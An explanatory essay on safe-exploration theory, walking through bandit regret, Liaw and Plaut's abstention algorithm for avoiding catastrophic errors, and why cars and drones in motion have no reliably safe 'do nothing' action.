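# The limits of catastrophe-avoiding learners in self-driving cars, drones and other systems that cannot stay inert

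## Learning by trial when some errors cannot be undone

Safe exploration is the study of how a machine can learn by trial and error without making a mistake it can never recover from. The problem arises for any learning system that acts in the physical world, such as a surgical robot, factory machine, self-driving car or drone. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees rely on trying every available action and keeping the ones that work. A smaller group has guarantees that hold even when some errors are irreparable, and some of these guarantees depend on letting the learner decline to act when a situation looks too unfamiliar. This suits a system that can safely do nothing. A car at motorway speed or a drone in the air cannot, so it is unclear how much of the guarantee applies to them.

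### Bandits, exploration and regret

The guarantees come from the theory of bandits, named after slot machines. A gambler facing a row of identical-looking machines can learn what each one pays only by playing it. In a contextual bandit, the learner also gets a hint each round, an input called the "context". It then picks one of a fixed set of actions and receives that action's reward, but never sees what rewards the other actions would have given.

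The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news website as a running example. Suppose the site has two headlines, one on sport and one on politics, and can tell whether a reader is on a phone or a desktop computer. Phone readers click on sport 10% of the time and on politics 4% of the time, while desktop readers click on sport 3% of the time and on politics 8% of the time. If the site knew these rates, it would show sport to phone readers and politics to desktop readers. But it starts without them, and when a phone reader ignores the politics headline, the site doesn't learn whether sport would have done better. It therefore has to explore by occasionally showing a headline that does not look best on the clicks so far, accepting that it will lose some clicks to gain information.

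Regret measures that price. For every round, take the reward of the best action for that input, subtract the reward of the action the learner chose, and add up the differences over all T rounds:

R(T) = Σₜ [ maxₐ r(xₜ, a) − r(xₜ, aₜ) ]

Here xₜ is the input in round t and aₜ is the chosen action. Each phone reader who gets the politics headline adds 0.06 of a click to the regret. A site that chose each phone reader's headline by coin toss would lose about 30 clicks per thousand phone readers, and its regret would keep growing in proportion to its readership. Theorists want sublinear regret, meaning that the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero. A learner with sublinear regret eventually does about as well per round as one that knew the click rates from the start.

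### Why standard methods can afford to try everything

The simplest algorithm that achieves this is Explore-First. Keep to the phone readers for a moment. The site shows each headline to N readers, compares the two click rates, and shows the winner to everybody else. It can lose clicks in two ways. During the trial phase, N readers get the worse headline, at a cost of at most 1 each. After the trial phase the site may be stuck with the wrong headline, because the averages misled it. But averages over N readers are very unlikely to be off by more than about √(log T / N), so a wrong choice can only happen when the headlines are nearly as good as each other, and it costs roughly that much per reader. The total is at most about

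N + T · √(log T / N)

A longer trial raises the first term and lowers the second. The two balance when N is about T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, and the regret is then also of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the site loses about 10,000 clicks over a million readers, or one per hundred readers, and a million clicks over a billion readers, or one per thousand.

The step that matters for cars is the limit on losses, "at most 1 each". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no single round can lose more than 1, and enough good rounds will dilute any fixed number of bad ones. The bound therefore holds even though Slivkins calls Explore-First's performance during the trial phase "terrible". Cleverer algorithms spread their experiments over time but rely on the same fact. Epsilon-greedy, for example, takes a random action with a small probability that shrinks as data comes in. *Concrete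 Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that exploration rules of this sort make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, which do not arise on a news site.

### Errors that later success cannot repay

If the same algorithm drove a car, we could keep the 0-to-1 scale by giving an uneventful trip a reward of 1 and a fatal crash a reward of 0. The theorem would still hold, but over a million trips it allows regret on the order of 10,000, and each unit of regret is a fatal crash. The actual number of crashes could be lower, but the bound is worthless as a safety guarantee. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make the general point in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that sublinear regret allows any number of mistakes, however severe, provided average regret goes to zero. They set a much stricter requirement that the total probability of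 disaster over the whole run go to zero.

In this literature, a catastrophe is an irreparable error of any size. A fatal crash is the standard example, because no amount of superb driving afterwards compensates for it (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*).

There are two common ways to represent catastrophe mathematically. One is to set no lower limit on rewards. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) do this while capping the reward for each round at 1, on the grounds that one action can do unlimited harm but rarely unlimited good. A single reward of −T then cancels everything that T perfect rounds could earn. They acknowledge that this is a little weaker than the everyday meaning of "irreparable", because the learner could earn back any particular loss over a long enough horizon. Later good performance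 cannot make up for a road death.

The other way is to give the environment a memory, so that actions affect which situation comes next, and to allow traps, which are situations with poor reward that no action can escape. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) distinguished traps from actions that bring only a temporary loss. Most later theory rules out traps by assumption. Either the environment resets at the start of every episode, or every situation can be reached from every other one, in which case there is no real danger, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) remark in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

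A less visible way to assume the problem away is to compare the agent only with the best that is still possible from wherever it ended up. By that standard, a car that has wrecked itself can still get a perfect score, because a wreck can do no better. Cohen and colleagues call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its prospects converge to the best still open to it. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, infinitely often, so if destruction stays within reach, it eventually gets destroyed. They proved that, with probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it has lost even the ability to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the true environment does not offer near-perfect reward forever.

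The theorem implies that even a smarter explorer cannot avoid the danger while leaving no possibility untested. This does not prove that learning cars must fail, because a car does not need to perform optimally in every computable universe, and a designer can set a weaker requirement.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

A toy problem shows how much less the designer has to ask for. An agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 in every later round, and the other leads to Hell, where it is always 0. The agent can't leave either place, and it can't tell beforehand which action leads where.

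Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability p. If the first action leads to Heaven, the agent lands in Hell with probability 1 − p, so its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)T. If the labels are swapped, its expected regret is pT. Whatever the value of p, one of these is at least T/2, so in at least one of the two worlds the regret is linear and the average loss per round never shrinks. More computing power or patience does not help, because the agent can learn where the actions lead only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice. Liaw and Plaut describe the bandit version, in which one action has unlimited positive reward and the other unlimited negative reward, and the agent again can only guess.

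Real choices seldom come with as little information as Heaven or Hell. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. The buyer needs very little prior knowledge to tell which purchase is safer. Heaven or Hell also shows that a guarantee has to draw on some information or option that the toy problem leaves out. Theorists have mostly used three such additions.

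- **The danger is known beforehand.** The designers tell the system which actions or situations to avoid. Amodei and colleagues mention a learning helicopter with a hard-coded routine that takes over and gains height whenever the machine gets too close to the ground. This works as long as the designers can list everything that might go wrong.
- **A mentor can be asked.** In an unfamiliar situation the learner turns to a person or a trusted system, which shows it what to do, so that it need not test the dangerous action itself.
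- **A safe fallback exists.** The learner always has at least one action that it can take without risk, even if that action achieves nothing.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Plaut and colleagues, for instance, count a policy known to be safe as a form of prior knowledge, and list the assumption that all errors are recoverable as a separate category.

### Telling familiar situations from unfamiliar ones

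A safe fallback alone does not solve Heaven or Hell, because an agent that always takes it avoids Hell but never finds Heaven, so its regret is still linear. To do better, the agent needs a basis for guessing what an action will do before trying it. In the work on fallbacks and mentors, that basis is similarity to situations the agent already understands.

An input is out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it is unlike the inputs the system trained on. Systems often fail on such inputs, and they can fail with full confidence. Plaut's research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites a 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that one cause was the car's inability to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a normal crosswalk. In the theory, the degree to which an input is OOD is its distance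 from familiar inputs.

Distance is only useful if nearby inputs have similar consequences. The standard way to state this is Lipschitz continuity, which means that the rewards at two inputs never differ by more than a constant L times the distance between them. Suppose a car's driving policy earns a reward of 0.8 in clear air, and each unit of distance is 100 metres of visibility lost to fog. If L is 0.5, the policy earns at least 0.3 with 100 metres less visibility, and its reward cannot drop below zero until the car has lost more than 160 metres. The car can therefore test its policy in light fog without risking much, and learn something about slightly thicker fog from the results. Without such a limit, the policy could earn 0.8 in clear air and still fail disastrously in the faintest mist.

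This is a strong assumption for vehicles. Two overtaking manoeuvres can differ by a hand's width, yet one ends in a near miss and the other in a head-on collision. Plaut concedes that Lipschitz-type smoothness conditions will handle such pairs poorly, because the situations are similar but only one is irreparable. A partial answer is that "distance" need not mean physical distance. In Plaut's example of a spot on an X-ray, if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart, although they look almost the same. Someone still has to find that encoding, or build a detector that behaves as though it had one.

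Existing OOD detectors do not always recognize when an agent should ask for help. Plaut reports an experiment in CoinRun, a simple video game, with an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand wall. Several established OOD detectors, used to decide when the agent should ask for help, did no better than asking at random. The coin's new position is a subtle change and may be unusually hard to detect, but subtle changes are also common on roads.

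### When the safe option is to do nothing

Of the three assumptions, the safe fallback looks the most attractive for machines that must work alone, because it requires neither a complete list of dangers nor a person on call. The simplest fallback is inaction. Liaw and Plaut describe their "abstain" action as "do nothing" and give it a reward of exactly zero for every input, however strange. Plaut also lets abstaining mean, more broadly, switching to any policy already known to be safe.

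Both readings leave open where a safe option comes from when the machine is in motion. Amodei and colleagues met this difficulty in 2016 while discussing a different problem, how to define a "passive" baseline for measuring a robot's side effects. They noted that suddenly ceasing to act "may be anything but passive" if the robot is carrying a heavy box. A car in the fast lane or a drone above a crowd is in the same position with more at stake. Doing nothing can itself cause the catastrophe, so a guarantee that rests on doing nothing may not hold.

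## How a bandit learner avoids catastrophe by abstaining

Liaw and Plaut presented their abstention bandit in May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning. Their agent has finished its training and has a task policy that works in familiar situations. It never changes that policy after deployment and only has to learn when to use it and when to do nothing.

A delivery drone on the ground fits this description. Before each delivery, it measures the wind, then either takes off under its trained flight policy or stays where it is, which is harmless, as the model requires.

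### The model

In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers describing the situation. For the drone, n could be 1 and x the wind strength. The inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution that the agent does not know. If the agent abstains, it receives exactly 0. If it commits, it runs the task policy and receives a reward r(x) plus random noise. r(x) is never above 1 but has no lower limit.

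The agent also learns nothing by abstaining. A drone that stays on the ground, for example, collects no data on how the flight would have gone.

The origin, x = 0, stands for a fully familiar situation, and committing there pays: r(0) > 0. The distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how OOD an input is, and Plaut notes that the agent must be able to compute this distance. The commit reward is also L-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Together these assumptions put a floor under the reward at any given distance:

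r(x) ≥ r(0) − L‖x‖ > −L‖x‖

With L = 1, committing on an input 5 units from the origin loses less than 5, while committing on one 500,000 units away could lose almost 500,000. The agent has this information before it tries anything, and it has no other information about unfamiliar inputs.

The agent can make two kinds of mistake. If it abstains when it should have committed, it adds r(x), which is at most 1, to its regret. If it commits when it should have abstained, it adds −r(x), which can be anything up to L‖x‖ and so is guaranteed to be small only near the origin.

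Earlier work on safe fallback actions, as Liaw and Plaut describe it, generally assumes that the agent can break a safety constraint only by a limited amount in one round, and that the fallback satisfies the constraint by a known margin. The agent can then explore aggressively with some known probability, because the margin covers the damage. Liaw and Plaut's model needs neither assumption, since it limits how fast rewards fall with distance but not how far they can fall. Other research studies bandits that can abstain in settings without catastrophes. Yang (2026), in *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention*, designed algorithms whose regret matches the theoretical lower bounds, but Liaw and Plaut note that this research does not address irreparable errors.

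### A reckless first commit can have infinite expected cost

UCB1, one of the main algorithms in Slivkins's textbook, starts by taking each action once. Liaw and Plaut proved that this can lead to infinite loss (their Theorem 4.1).

1. Choose a distribution of inputs whose average distance from the origin is infinite.
2. Let the commit reward be r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖. This satisfies every assumption of the model: it is 1 at the origin, never exceeds 1, and falls at rate L.
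3. An agent that commits in the first round, whatever the input, receives 1 − L‖x₁‖. It could have had 0 by abstaining, so its regret for that round is at least L‖x₁‖ − 1.
4. Average this over all possible first inputs. The average of ‖x₁‖ is infinite, so the expected regret is infinite too. Later rounds cannot bring it down, because regret in a round is never negative.

The Cauchy distribution is a standard example of a distribution with an infinite average distance from the centre. Its curve looks like a bell with very heavy tails. In its basic form, half of all draws land within 1 unit of the centre. Far from the centre, inputs become about half as common each time the distance doubles. For example, inputs between 100 and 200 units away are about half as common as those between 50 and 100, but they are also twice as far away. Each doubling therefore adds about 0.44 to the average distance,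 and since the distance can keep doubling without limit, the average is infinite.

The result also covers an agent that commits in the first round with some fixed probability or that abstains for a fixed number of rounds and then commits blindly. Waiting does not help because the agent learns nothing while it waits.

The theorem applies only when the average distance is infinite, and it does not imply that most reckless agents do badly. With L = 1 and Cauchy inputs, half of all first commits land where the reward is positive. The infinite average comes from rare, enormous losses. A safety guarantee is supposed to exclude these losses, so an algorithm that ignores them has failed even if most of its runs go well.

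### No algorithm succeeds when every input is far away

Caution also has limits. Suppose every input in a run of T rounds lies at distance exactly T from the origin, and consider two possible worlds. In the good world, the task policy generalizes perfectly, and r(x) = 1 everywhere. In the bad world, r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, so every commit earns 1 − LT, which is a heavy loss when T is large.

Until the agent first commits, it receives only zeros in either world, so it cannot tell the two apart. The probability p that it commits at least once during the run is therefore the same in both.

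- In the bad world, the first commit alone costs LT − 1. The expected regret is at least p(LT − 1).
- In the good world, an agent that never commits misses a reward of 1 in every round. The expected regret is at least (1 − p)T.

The average of these two amounts is at least half the smaller of LT − 1 and T, because p and 1 − p add up to 1. At least one of the worlds must have regret that large, and this bound grows linearly with T. No algorithm can therefore guarantee sublinear regret, which is Liaw and Plaut's Theorem 4.2. For example, with L = 1 and T = 1,000, every algorithm has an expected regret of about 500 or more in at least one of the two worlds.

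The agent again faces the Heaven or Hell problem, but it can now abstain. Abstaining is safe, though it can lose the agent up to 1 per round. Liaw and Plaut conclude that an agent whose inputs all lie this far out must abstain every time.

The construction is artificial in that the inputs move further from the origin as the planned run gets longer. Wind does not behave like that. If the distribution stays fixed, a large enough ball around the origin contains nearly all the inputs, which makes a positive result possible.

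### The algorithm line by line

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm needs to know T, L and the noise level σ before it starts. It then works as follows.

1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the origin.
2. Cut the input space into cubes, called bins, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). Every bin that touches the ball is trusted, and together these bins form the trusted region.
3. For each trusted bin, keep a count k of the commits made there and the average reward μ̂ from those commits. Both start at zero.
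4. If a new input falls outside the trusted region, abstain. This rule never changes during the run.
5. If the input falls in a trusted bin, compute μ̂ + γ(k) + L√n·w. If the total is below zero, abstain.
6. Otherwise commit, observe the reward, and update k and μ̂ for that bin.

The test in step 5 certifies a bin as harmful. Its starting point is the average reward so far, to which it adds two allowances. The term γ(k) allows for bad luck:

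γ(k) = √( σ_w² · ln(2T⁴) / (c·k) ), where σ_w² = σ² + nL²w²

Here c is a fixed constant, and σ_w² combines the random noise with the variation of the reward inside the bin. This allowance shrinks as commits accumulate. The other allowance, L√n·w, covers the differences between inputs in the same bin. The cube's diagonal has length √n·w, so rewards inside the cube can differ by at most L times that length. If the total is still negative, committing almost certainly loses on every input in the bin. The agent then stops committing there, so k and μ̂ stop changing and the bin stays closed for the rest of the run.

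Before the first commit in a bin, γ(0) is infinite and the test cannot fail, so the agent commits the first time it meets any trusted bin. On their conference poster, Liaw and Plaut label μ̂ + γ(k) as "UCB", short for upper confidence bound. UCB1 is named after this quantity and always picks the action with the highest value of it. The algorithm's caution comes only from the ball, since inside the trusted region it optimistically treats every bin as good until the evidence shows otherwise.

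If the very first input lies just inside the edge of the ball, the agent commits, although it has never tested anything closer to the origin. A more cautious learner might start near the origin and work outwards as it gains experience. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the algorithm ignores what a commit in one bin reveals about neighbouring bins, and that evidence that a bin is good could justify enlarging the trusted region around it.

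### A run of 500,000 rounds

With one input dimension (n = 1) and T = 500,000, the ball has radius ln 500,000 ≈ 13.1 and the bins have width 500,000^(−1/3) ≈ 0.0126. About 2,080 bins cover the interval from −13.1 to 13.1.

The input distribution determines how often the agent has to abstain because an input is too far out. With standard Cauchy inputs, the chance of landing more than 13.1 from the centre is about 4.8%, so the agent abstains on about 24,200 of the 500,000 rounds without learning whether that was right. With Gaussian inputs of variance 5, the edge of the ball is almost six standard deviations from the centre, so the expected number of such rounds in the whole run is about 0.002.

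Let the reward be r(x) = 1 − |x|, the same function as in the proof about reckless first commits, with L = 1. Committing earns a positive reward within 1 unit of the origin and a negative reward beyond it. With Cauchy inputs, about 45% of first-round inputs fall inside the trusted region but beyond 1 unit. The agent commits on all of them, and it can lose as much as 12. Because it abstains outside the trusted region even before it has collected any data, its expected regret for that round is just under 1, whereas an agent that commits regardless of the input has infinite expected regret.

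The certification test then closes some harmful bins much faster than others. When the noise has variance 1 and the constant c has its usual value of ½, γ(k) is about 10.3/√k.

- **11 units out**, each commit loses 10 on average. The test typically closes the bin after two commits, at a total cost of about 20.
- **2 units out**, each commit loses 1. The agent needs about 110 commits to be sure, and loses about 110.
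- **1.1 units out**, each commit loses only 0.1. Certification would take roughly 14,000 commits, but Cauchy inputs fall in this bin only about 900 times. The agent keeps committing until the end of the run and loses about 90.

The agent identifies the worst bins most quickly, which limits the total damage. But it still has to make at least one bad commit to identify each of them.

### What the regret bound pays for

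Liaw and Plaut's main result, Theorem 5.2, bounds the expected regret of this algorithm. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

The poster calls the part before the plus sign "discretization error", which is the loss from bad commits inside the trusted region. The part after it, "tail error", is the loss from abstaining outside that region, where the agent misses at most 1 unit of reward per round.

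The exponent comes from the choice of bin width, w. Suppose each commit in a harmful bin loses h on average. Certification takes about ln T / h² commits, so the bin loses about ln T / h in total. This loss is largest for the mildest bins that the test can still close, where h is about w and the loss is about ln T / w per bin. There are about (ln T / w)^n bins, so together they lose about (ln T / w)^(n+1). Bins that lose less than about w per commit may never close, but over T rounds they cannot lose more than about wT. Narrower bins reduce wT but increase the other loss. Ignoring logarithms, the two balance when w^(n+2) = 1/T, so the algorithm uses w = T^(−1/(n+2)).

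This calculation relies on the bin averages being accurate, but the rewards in a bin are not obviously independent samples, because the number of times the agent commits there depends on the rewards it has already received there. Liaw and Plaut solve this with a device from Slivkins called a reward tape. Imagine that each bin has a tape listing in advance every reward it will ever give, and that the agent receives the next reward on the tape each time it commits there. The algorithm treats all inputs in a bin alike, so this imaginary process gives the same results as the real one, and the rewards on the tape are independent. Every average therefore stays within its allowance γ(k) throughout the run with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

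Even if the averages are badly off, the agent never commits outside the trusted region, so no single commit can have an expected loss of much more than L ln T. This cap depends only on the Lipschitz assumption and on measuring distance correctly.

For any fixed distribution, the chance that an input lies beyond ln T shrinks to zero as T grows, so both parts of the bound are sublinear, but the speed varies greatly between distributions. With Gaussian inputs, the tail error vanishes. If the chance of an input beyond distance R falls like e^(−cR) for some c below 1, the tail error is about T^(1−c). With Cauchy inputs, the chance of an input beyond ln T falls only in proportion to 1/ln T. The agent gives up on 4.8% of inputs when T is 500,000 and 3.1% when T is a billion, and it would take more than 10^27 rounds to get down to 1%.

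A designer who knew the tails were this heavy could let the radius grow faster. With a radius of T^(1/4), under 0.4% of Cauchy inputs fall outside the ball at a billion rounds. But the radius is then 178 instead of 21, and the largest loss the agent risks on a single commit grows proportionally.

The theorem describes what happens as T becomes very large and gives little information about shorter runs. With n = 1 and constants left out, the discretization error, T^(2/3)·(ln T)², is about 1.1 million at T = 500,000, while an agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most 500,000. The error drops below T only after about 24 million rounds. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but for a run of 500,000 rounds the evidence has to come from simulations.

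### Simulations

Liaw and Plaut ran their algorithm on artificial one-dimensional inputs for up to 500,000 rounds. They used two input distributions, a Gaussian with variance 5 and a standard Cauchy, and two reward functions, r(x) = 1 and r(x) = 1 − |x|. The noise had variance 1. They compared the algorithm with three baselines: always committing, always abstaining, and Lipschitz UCB1, which divides the inputs into bins and runs UCB1 in each. They ran each algorithm ten times with different random seeds.

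The table below gives the expected regret of the two fixed strategies over 500,000 rounds, calculated from the set-up. The last two columns describe the simulated outcomes in words.

| Inputs | Commit reward | Always commit | Always abstain | Lipschitz UCB1 | Cautious algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | does well | does well |
| Cauchy | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | does well | does well |
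| Gaussian | 1 − \|x\| | about 480,000 | about 88,000 | does well | does well |
| Cauchy | 1 − \|x\| | infinite | about 140,000 | fails badly | does well |

Caution makes a decisive difference only in the bottom row. With Gaussian inputs, the most distant of 500,000 draws is typically about 11 units from the origin, which is inside the ball, so reckless exploration cannot do much harm. With Cauchy inputs, it is typically hundreds of thousands of units away, and a single commit there can wipe out everything the agent could earn in the whole run.

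Caution also loses reward when the task policy happens to work everywhere. With Cauchy inputs and a reward of 1, the cautious algorithm misses about 24,200 in total reward that Lipschitz UCB1 can collect. It cannot detect this loss because it never tests an input outside the ball.

Liaw and Plaut present these runs as an illustration and say that rigorous experimental validation was beyond the scope of the paper. The inputs were independent draws, as the theorem requires, and the distance from the origin was the size of the number, so no OOD detector could get it wrong. Both reward functions are also very well behaved, and neither has a dangerous region close to familiar inputs, which would be the natural test for an algorithm that commits on its first visit to every trusted bin. The only competing algorithm that learned anything ignores risk. Liaw and Plaut had planned to include a risk-sensitive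 bandit algorithm but could not find one that allowed a fair comparison.

### What the algorithm needs to know

Liaw and Plaut list several limitations. Inputs may drift or depend on what came before, and real rewards may jump instead of changing smoothly. The algorithm also needs values for L, σ² and T, which a designer may not have.

Overestimating L and σ to be safe makes the agent take more risks, because both numbers enter the test as allowances in favour of committing. Larger values therefore keep harmful bins open for longer. If the designer overstates σ by a factor of ten, the agent needs up to a hundred times as many bad commits to close a bin. If the designer understates σ, the agent may permanently close good bins after a little bad luck, which reduces its reward but does not endanger anyone.

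When the number of rounds T is unknown, Liaw and Plaut suggest the standard doubling trick. The agent runs the algorithm for 2 rounds, then restarts it for 4, then 8, and so on. Slivkins notes that this preserves the theoretical guarantee but that forgetting everything after each phase is not very practical. Forgetting is a particular nuisance here because the agent loses track of which bins are harmful and has to commit in them again to find out. A run of 500,000 rounds would contain eighteen phases.

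The number of input dimensions is a bigger obstacle. The exponent (n+1)/(n+2) rises from 2/3 in one dimension to 11/12 in ten. Ignoring logarithms, cutting the average regret per round to a tenth in ten dimensions takes a trillion times as many rounds. With ten dimensions and T = 500,000, the trusted region contains more than 10^16 bins, so unless the inputs cluster tightly, nearly every trusted input lands in a bin that the agent has never visited, and the agent commits there. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, so a vehicle would need a much more compact description of its surroundings. Liaw and Plaut do not expect to remove the dependence on dimension entirely, but they suggest that the rate could improve if the inputs really vary in only a few ways.

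### Irreparable only for a fixed T

For vehicles, this model's most important limitation is that a long enough run can absorb any given loss, so an error is irreparable only for a fixed T. Liaw and Plaut suggest that inescapable traps may better model errors that are irreparable however large T is.

The algorithm applies this relative standard by using a larger ball for longer runs, with a radius of 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 20.7 for a billion. An agent with a longer run ahead therefore takes bigger risks from the first round, because it has more time to make up its losses. The algorithm is designed to allow losses inside the trusted region, which Liaw and Plaut describe as mistakes that are "bad but not catastrophic". That is reasonable for money or damaged parcels, but a fatal crash is just as bad in a fleet that will make a billion trips as in one that will make a thousand.

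Giving a crash a reward of −T, however long the run, would not rescue the guarantee, because the Lipschitz assumption rules out so large a loss near the origin. A commit at distance ‖x‖ from the origin loses less than L‖x‖, so a loss of T can occur only at a distance of more than T/L. With L = 1 and T = 500,000, any crash must be more than 500,000 units from the origin, while the trusted region ends at about 13. The agent is safe inside that region because the model assumes that nothing deadly happens near a familiar situation.

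Suppose instead that a crash with a loss of 500,000 can happen 10 units from the origin, in conditions only moderately different from those in training. The Lipschitz constant L must then be more than 50,000. The radius of the ball does not depend on L, so it is still 13.1, and the agent commits the first time it meets those conditions. The theorem still holds, because a larger L multiplies the regret bound. Over ten billion rounds, a loss of 500,000 is a small fraction of what the agent could earn, so the average regret can still tend to zero despite the crash.

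## Why a moving vehicle has no neutral action

Liaw and Plaut list autonomous driving among the applications that motivate their work, but their guarantee relies on an abstain action that is always safe. A machine has such an action only if it can stay inert, meaning it can do nothing for as long as necessary without the situation getting worse. The delivery drone can stay inert on the ground, but not once it has taken off.

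A vehicle's computer sends commands to the motors, brakes and steering tens to a thousand times a second, and the vehicle keeps moving between commands even if the learner has no basis for choosing the next one. "Doing nothing" could mean sending no command, repeating the last command, or bringing the vehicle to rest. These have different results, and none is reliably harmless.

### Sending no command

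When a driver lets go of the steering wheel, the front wheels tend to straighten and the car continues straight. If the road curves with radius R, a car moving at speed v is about (vt)²/2R to the side of its intended path after t seconds. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a curve with a radius of 500 m, this distance is 0.9t² metres. The car drifts 1 m, roughly the gap between a car and the edge of its lane, in 1.05 seconds. After 2 seconds it is 3.6 m off course, about the width of a lane.

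*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of ways to limit an AI system's effects on its surroundings, uses the same example of a self-driving car that is about to enter a curve and will crash if it does nothing. According to the review, comparisons with inaction need a time window long enough to catch delayed effects. On the 500 m curve, a half-second window would show only 22 cm of drift.

A multirotor, a drone held up by several upward-facing propellers, does even worse. With no thrust at a height of 100 m, it hits the ground in about 4.5 seconds at 44 m/s, ignoring air resistance. A fixed-wing drone can at least glide. If it is stable enough to keep its wings level and loses 1 m of height for every 10 m it travels, it covers a kilometre from the same height. At 15 m/s that takes a little over a minute, but it still comes down wherever it is heading.

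### Repeating the last command

Wireless links sometimes lose commands on the way to a machine, so control engineers have studied whether the machine should then apply zero input or repeat the last command. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, worked out the best fixed controller for each strategy and found that neither strategy performed better in general, even for very simple systems with a single variable.

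In the middle of a steady bend, a car that holds its steering angle follows the road, while a car that straightens its wheels runs off it. Where the bend ends and the road straightens, the car should straighten its wheels, because holding the angle would take it off the road at the same rate, 0.9t² metres after t seconds. The better choice depends on what the road does next, and a learner that abstains because the situation is unfamiliar may not have that information.

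A multirotor has the same problem with wind. Suppose its controller freezes while it is leaning 5° into a gust, and it keeps that angle and its height after the gust passes. It then accelerates sideways at about 0.86 m/s² and, again ignoring air resistance, travels 43 m in ten seconds.

### Coming to rest

Stopping is closer to what people usually mean by a safe default, but it takes time and room. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 30 m/s takes 5.5 seconds and 90 m to stop, including 15 m before the brakes act. It also has to keep steering, because braking in a straight line on the 500 m curve would leave it 8 m off its path. Once stopped, it is standing in a motorway lane, and a car coming up behind at 30 m/s also needs 90 m to stop. Stopping in lane and pulling over are real fallback manoeuvres, but they require perception and control throughout.

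A multirotor comes to rest by hovering, which needs constant corrections and drains the battery. If it can hover for 25 minutes and needs 5 to fly home, it can wait for up to 20 minutes. After that it can no longer get home, though it can still land nearby if there is somewhere to land.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so at half its minimum flying speed the wing can carry only a quarter of the aircraft's weight. The closest the aircraft can come to waiting is to fly in circles. At 15 m/s and a bank angle of 30°, each circle has a radius of about 40 m, and the aircraft must avoid any obstacles along it.

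Even a safe stop can do harm if the vehicle's job is to watch something. A drone might be tracking a swimmer in difficulty for a lifeguard. If it lands because the light has become unfamiliar, the drone is safe, but the lifeguard may lose sight of the swimmer.

### When a crash is already certain

The irreparable error often happens some time before the crash. Fraichard and Asama (2004) made this precise in *Inevitable collision states*. A vehicle is in such a state if, given how it can move and how the obstacles move, it will eventually hit something whatever it does. In *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of the textbook *Planning Algorithms*, LaValle gives the example of a robotic vehicle heading for a large wall at 100 km/h from 2 m away.

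For a car that can only brake, the boundary is easy to calculate. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the strongest possible braking. If the brakes act at once, a collision is inevitable when

d < v²/2b

The critical distance grows with the square of the speed. With a braking deceleration of b = 6 m/s², it is 8.3 m at 10 m/s, 33 m at 20 m/s and 75 m at 30 m/s.

A car that is 80 m from the wall at 30 m/s can still stop with 5 m to spare, but it covers those 5 m in 0.17 seconds, so it will hit the wall if it does nothing for longer than that. If it starts braking 60 m from the wall, it hits the wall 2.8 seconds later at 13 m/s, or 48 km/h. During those 2.8 seconds the car is undamaged but already in what learning theorists call a trap, because no control input can prevent the crash.

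The point of no return can also lie far from any visible obstacle. LaValle describes a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Once inside, it may have no way to avoid a crash. If so, every state from which it cannot avoid entering the cave is also an inevitable collision state.

LaValle also notes that this difficulty disappears for driftless systems, which stay where they are when they receive no input. If the obstacles don't move, such a system can always avoid a collision by doing nothing, so its only inevitable collision states are those in which it is already in collision. A very slow robot comes close to this because it can stop almost on the spot. Liaw and Plaut's abstain action makes sense for machines like these, but a vehicle at speed has momentum that carries it forward even if it abstains.

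### Having a way out is not the same as being able to wait

A state is viable if at least one way of controlling the system from there avoids failure forever. The set of all viable states is the viability kernel, a concept that *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) credits to Aubin (1990). *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) points out that from any state outside the kernel, the system fails within a finite time.

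Researchers define "safe" in different ways. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a state safe if nothing has gone wrong yet, even if something is bound to. Its example is a car that is on a slope and has too weak an engine to climb back up. The state is safe because the car has not crashed yet, but it is not viable because no action can prevent a crash.

The abstention guarantee needs more than viability. The two conditions for a starting state x are:

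- **Viable:** some control strategy starting from x avoids failure forever.
- **Inert:** the particular strategy of doing nothing, starting from x, avoids failure forever.

All inert states are viable, but so are many others. The car 80 m from the wall is in a viable state that is not inert, because it can avoid a crash by braking but will crash if it doesn't. A competent driver on a motorway spends nearly the whole trip in such states.

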